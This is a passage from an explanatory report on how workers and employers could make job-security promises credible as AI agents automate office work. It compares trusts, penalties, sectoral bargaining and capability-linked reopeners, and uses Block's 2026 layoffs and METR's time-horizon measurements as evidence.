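The furlough limits were hard to challenge partly because they were loose enough to cost the airline almost nothing. If a guarantee stopped a bankrupt insurer from saving $3.2 million a year, the insurer would have much more reason to challenge it, and a judge might well find it necessary to remove it. Workers might then receive no compensation. Under the rulings in the Northwest Airlines bankruptcy, according to the law firm Cadwalader, rejecting a union contract with a court's approval is not a breach, so workers have no claim for damages. A $121,000 penalty in the union contract could disappear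 with it. Money that a trustee already holds for the workers is much safer, provided the trust is legally separate from the company and its creditors.

### Binding the whole industry

None of these devices helps a company whose rivals undercut it. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' example, a firm that limited its automation lost money when its rivals automated more, but gained when they all held back. Sectoral bargaining could get them all to hold back by putting the whole industry under one contract. An insurer that kept its clerks would then no longer have to match the prices of competitors that had dismissed theirs.

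*Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, an October 2026 report by Aurelia Glass for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers when technology changes, and that sectoral bargaining can help. The think tank's earlier explainer, *4 things to know about sectoral bargaining*, says that it keeps workers represented as firms open and close, and makes it harder for a company to escape union terms by restructuring. Otherwise, an employer can move automated work to a new subsidiary. The explainer also cites the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that contracts cover a high and stable share of workers only where sectoral bargaining predominates. That finding does not show whether the contracts protected jobs from automation.

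The United States would need new institutions for this. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes industry standard boards alongside sectoral bargaining, and Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* suggests industry-wide bargaining limited to the use of AI. States may be able to start building these institutions. Block and Sachs's *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (2026) points to the 70,000 rideshare drivers in Massachusetts who won a union in spring 2026.

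One argument against sectoral bargaining is that an industry-wide ban on layoffs would not affect a start-up that has always processed claims with AI agents, because it has no clerks to lay off. To cover such a firm, the agreement would have to require minimum staffing or charge a fee for each automated claim, much as East Coast ports pay royalties on containers. Even those terms might not apply to a foreign competitor.

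Common terms also treat strong and weak companies alike. A large insurer could afford to keep its clerks through a bad year when doing so would bankrupt a small insurer, and large companies might welcome terms that drive out smaller rivals. German industry agreements often include opening clauses, which let a struggling firm depart from the common terms, usually with the union's consent. But each exception lets another firm undercut those that still follow the terms.

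Customers would pay as well, because no insurer would cut its prices to pass on the savings from AI. For an insurer with 400,000 policies, keeping 100 clerks at $32,000 a year each would add $8 a year to the cost of each policy. Most customers would hardly notice that, but it would grow as AI took over more of the work. The objection about outsiders seems the most serious for AI, since new firms can enter an industry like insurance with very few employees.

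### How the devices compare

These ratings are judgments, not measurements. They assume a promise of no layoffs for five years, whatever the cause. A promise limited to layoffs caused by AI would be harder to verify in every row.

| Device | Enforcement | Verification | Cost to the employer | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in trust | Strong: a trustee already holds it | Easy: any layoff triggers payment | High: ties up about $121,000 per job at first | Medium: can include agreed exceptions |
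| Severance or fixed penalty | Medium: workers may have to sue, and bankruptcy can cancel it | Easy: payroll shows who has gone | Low until it cuts jobs | High: the employer can pay and go ahead |
| Arbitration with a freeze | Strong: stops the change before people lose their jobs | Medium: the union must learn of the plan in time | Medium: about $270,000 a month for 100 jobs | Medium: the freeze ends with the ruling |
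| Union veto | Strong while the contract lasts | Medium: new software is easy to miss | High: the union can charge for its consent | Medium: anything is possible if both sides agree |
| Board seats | Weak: workers rarely have a majority | Good: directors see plans early | Low: mainly slower decisions | High: the board can change its mind |
| Worker ownership | Weak: a majority can vote to dismiss a minority | Good: owners can demand the accounts | High for existing owners, who must give up shares | High: the owners can change the terms |
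| Terms that bind a buyer | Strong if a regulator or union can go to court | Easy: an outsider can count heads | Medium: may lower the sale price | Low: only stated exceptions apply |
| Public-contract conditions | Medium: officials can withhold payment but may need the supplier | Medium: officials must inspect payrolls | Medium: higher bids pass some of it to taxpayers | Medium: terms can change at renewal |
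| Sector-wide agreement | Medium: binds rivals but not outsiders | Medium: there are many employers to check | Lower per firm, because rivals pay too | Low, unless it has an opening clause |

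## What changes when AI agents can do most of a job?

In late 2026, AI agents can finish some tasks that would take a skilled person a week. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on METR's software tasks, at about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee. METR published its latest update in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra manage tasks of about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

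The models do less well when a task calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that OpenAI's own data show the same gap. An insurer's agent is therefore likely to learn to handle claims with clear rules before it can be trusted with hardship cases. An insurer would also not accept an agent that got half its files wrong, but agents are more reliable on shorter tasks, and many claims take less than an hour.

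Some employers planned for smaller workforces before agents could do most of a job, and their plans didn't require layoffs. *CEOs Look to AI to Replace Workers* collects statements from 2025. Amazon's chief executive expected AI to reduce its corporate workforce within a few years. Shopify told employees to explain why AI couldn't meet their goals before asking for new hires, and the retailer Williams-Sonoma planned to "focus on using AI to offset headcount growth".

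### Block's cuts

On 26 February 2026, Block, the American payments company behind Cash App and Square, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote that AI tools and "smaller and flatter teams" had changed how to run a company, and that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). He said the business was strong. Block's shares rose nearly 18% the next day.

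Dorsey has given other reasons for the layoffs. In February he acknowledged that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. In December Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that he also blamed a chain of command that slowed down information. If Block had promised not to lay anyone off because of AI, its lawyers could have quoted its own chief executive to argue that the layoffs had other causes.

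Block has grown since the cuts. Gross profit in the third quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier, while spending on product development fell 11%, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), which says AI and automation are filling the staffing gap. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending. That lending carries risks, and losses on loans and other customer debts rose 65.6% to $601.7 million, according to Shaju and Srivastava's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026). Block has shown that it can grow for a few quarters with far fewer people, but it hasn't shown that agents now do the work of the 4,000 who left.

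Dorsey had said he preferred one large cut because repeated rounds were "destructive to morale, to focus and to the trust" of customers and shareholders, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dorsey's Block to Cut Over 4,000 Jobs, Citing AI Driven Shift*. On 4 November Block began cutting jobs again, in customer operations and other departments. The internal notice mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. Dorsey had never promised that February's cuts would be the last, though employees who stayed could reasonably have hoped they would be.

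### The gain from breaking a promise grows

Block expects its February job cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, and by September it had recorded $495 million in restructuring charges for them. Across 4,000 jobs, that is a saving of $200,000 to $225,000 per job each year, against a one-off cost of about $124,000, which Block would recover in about seven months. If Block had guaranteed those jobs for five years, the penalty for breaking the guarantee would have had to exceed $758,000 per job to deter the cuts, compared with $121,000 for the insurer's clerk. The $758,000 figure assumes a 10% discount rate and excludes any lost cooperation.

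The saving from replacing a worker can also outgrow a fixed penalty during a contract, but the saving on pay has a ceiling. If a clerk costs $80,000 a year, the insurer can't save more than that on her pay, even if the agent is free. Over five years, that saving is worth at most $303,000 today. A penalty of that size would cover the saving on pay however far the price of AI fell, but few employers would agree to it. It might still be too small if agents did more than the clerk, for instance by settling claims overnight and attracting customers from slower rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that such gains in market share cancel out if every firm automates, but each firm still has a reason to pursue them.

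### Strikes in offices and strikes on site

The Daily News kept printing during its 1974 dispute with the printers, and AI agents could let many more employers keep operating during disputes. Suppose the insurer loses $100,000 of business each day its 100 clerks are on strike but saves about $31,000 in pay, for a net loss of about $69,000 a day. If agents can handle 80% of the claims, the lost business falls to $20,000 a day, and the insurer gains about $11,000 a day from the strike. The clerks could stay out for months without putting any pressure on it.

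American law lets employers permanently replace workers who strike over pay, but employers have to find and train the replacements. An insurer whose AI agents already process claims could give them the strikers' claims too.

Strikes remain effective where the work needs people on site, because an AI agent can't draw blood or repair a crane. Electricians in the data-centre boom that Hsu and Martin describe could still stop work by walking off a site.

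Requiring a person to take legal responsibility protects fewer jobs when agents can do most of the work. If the law requires a licensed adjuster to approve large claims, one adjuster might approve claims prepared by agents that have replaced nine of her colleagues. She would have more bargaining power than before, but a licensed manager could stand in for her during a strike. Office workers therefore have good reason to negotiate before their employer starts using agents.

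### Rivals with no promises to keep

After Block announced job cuts in February, the economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that if a few companies made similar cuts, competition might push others to do the same. The pressure can also come from new companies, which have no earlier promises to keep.

A start-up's advantage over the insurer depends on how much of the work agents can do. Keeping 100 clerks added $8 a year to the cost of each of the insurer's 400,000 policies. If agents could replace 1,000 of its employees and save $40,000 on each, keeping them all would add $100. Many customers who would ignore $8 would change insurers for $100. The start-up may not have to build its own agents, because Block, for one, is now selling the tools it developed for its own staff.

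An insurance start-up still needs time to get a licence, raise enough capital to pay claims and earn customers' trust. Meanwhile, a closed-group guarantee gets cheaper for an established insurer. If 10% of the protected employees leave each year and the insurer doesn't replace them, the extra cost falls from $100 a policy to $59 after five years. An insurer might be able to keep such a promise for that long, but the same promise would be much riskier for a software company whose customers can switch in an afternoon.

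### Contracts that outlast the technology

Many union contracts last between three and six years. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about 1,000 times longer at the end of a three-year contract. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast. Even one doubling a year would make them eight times longer. The pace can also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

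Job-security clauses that name a tool become outdated fastest. In 1963, New York's printers won a ban on layoffs caused by punched paper tape, but the ban was of little use against the machines that came later. A clause that names a task lasts somewhat longer, but employers can still get around it. An insurer might agree that only clerks will approve claims above $5,000, then redesign the process so that most of those claims no longer need separate approval. A clause that bans all layoffs until a set date, such as 2030, applies whatever software the insurer buys.

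Broad wording about technology can also last. Ontario's hospital arbitrators decided in August 2026 that an existing article on technological change covered AI. And an employer that can't predict what agents will do in 2032 will want large concessions in return for guaranteeing an outcome until then, or will refuse.

Workers may do better with a long guarantee against layoffs and frequent talks about everything else. Fast-changing technology is a reason to renegotiate often, but if AI agents are weakening workers' ability to strike, each negotiation is likely to go worse for them than the last.

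### People not yet hired

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing entry-level work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. This estimate accounts for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. A revised version of the paper in November 2025 kept the main result.

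Other studies found smaller effects. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than in earlier periods of new technology. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. These results don't necessarily contradict the payroll study, since an average can hide a fall in employment among young people in a few occupations. But higher interest rates and a correction after the technology industry's hiring boom could explain part of the American fall. All three studies predate agents that can work for a week.

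A 2025 study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger has the most bearing on job guarantees. It found that junior employment fell at American firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that didn't, mainly because adopters slowed hiring, not because more juniors left. Few American workers have job guarantees, so guarantees can't have caused much of this. Employers seem to find it easier not to hire people than to dismiss them.

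A guarantee for current staff adds to that tendency. Suppose AI cuts the number of clerks the insurer needs from 100 to 70, and 10% leave each year. Without a guarantee, it lays off 30 and then hires seven a year to replace those who leave, or 21 in three years. With a guarantee, it lays off nobody, but it still has 73 clerks after three years, so it hires none of those 21 people.

A union could ask for a minimum number of trainees each year, but its members would be using their bargaining power for people who don't yet have a vote. The insurer has its own reason to agree, because today's trainees would handle its hardest cases in ten years. That reason gets weaker if the insurer expects agents to handle those cases too.

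### Terms that adjust as AI improves

| Term | What happens as AI improves | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reopener tied to measured capability | Talks restart once agents pass an agreed test | Not in the contracts described here. New York's 1960 container award came close, because either side could seek a new royalty rate if containers destroyed more or fewer jobs than expected |
| Penalty indexed to savings | The employer pays more for a breach as replacing people saves more | Only roughly. Detroit's jobs bank kept paying most or all of a worker's wages, so replacing her saved little |
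| Shared gains | Workers' payments rise with the savings | Yes, by New York newspapers in 1963 and at Kaiser Steel in the same year |
| Guaranteed income or retraining | The worker keeps the support even if the job goes | Yes, on the New York docks and at Kaiser Permanente |

A capability reopener needs a measure that both sides trust. METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate, but its exact level is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 40 hours might really be 17 or 92. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of that size would move the date of the reopener by only about four months either way.

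A bigger problem is that the time horizon measures software tasks, not insurance claims. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Public tests can also lag behind what a laboratory knows. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.

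The insurer and its union could run their own test instead. Every quarter, an agent could process 200 randomly chosen closed claims, and a joint panel could mark the results without knowing which were the agent's. Talks would begin once the agent got at least 60% right without help. With 200 claims, a score of 60% could reflect a true rate anywhere between about 53% and 67%, so the contract might require two scores of at least 60% in a row.

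The contract also has to specify which terms reopen for negotiation. If passing the test let the insurer reopen the job guarantee, the clerks would lose their protection just as they began to need it. The talks could instead cover training, severance and shared gains, while the guarantee stayed in force until both sides agreed on a new one.

An indexed penalty requires someone to measure the saving, and the employer controls the accounts. The West Coast dock agreements of 1960 and 1966 avoided this problem by having employers pay a fixed sum each year. A multiple of the worker's own pay is also easier to calculate than the saving. Because of the ceiling on savings, AI progress alone is unlikely to make a large enough multiple too small.

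Shared gains compensate workers but may not keep them in their jobs. Kaiser Steel in California, a separate company from the hospital group, gave workers about a third of its savings in labour and materials, and also protected them from layoffs caused by new technology. The protection matters because an employer that shares its savings can still gain by cutting jobs. If the insurer saves $40,000 by replacing a clerk and pays out 30%, it keeps $28,000. If the other $12,000 goes to the remaining clerks, they also profit from their colleague's departure.

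### Promising support and not the job

Some people think employers should promise workers pay, training and time to look for work to help them through the change, rather than promise to keep their jobs, because employers can't know which jobs will exist in five years. A guarantee of a particular job can keep someone in a disappearing line of work until she is 55, when she would have been better off leaving at 45. It also gives her nothing if the employer goes bankrupt. Sweden's job security councils, which employers and unions set up from the 1970s onwards, avoid that problem because many employers pay into a shared fund that helps workers laid off by any of them.

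Promises of support are also easier to make credible. Suppose the insurer promises any clerk it lays off a year's pay of $50,000 and $10,000 for training. Breaking that promise would save it at most $60,000 per clerk, however capable agents become. It could back the promise by putting $6 million in trust for 100 clerks, about half of what an open five-year job guarantee would need. The amount wouldn't have to grow as AI improved.

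But $60,000 may not cover what the clerk loses. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that people who lost long-held jobs at struggling firms still earned about 25% less several years later. For a clerk on $50,000, that is $12,500 a year, which would use up the whole package within five years. Retraining is also risky if agents are becoming able to do the new job too, and it doesn't by itself create a vacancy.

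The case for support is therefore strongest when the amounts are large and the employer sets them before it wants to cut anyone. Block set its own terms for each round of layoffs, and the health cover it offered fell from six months in February to three months by November.
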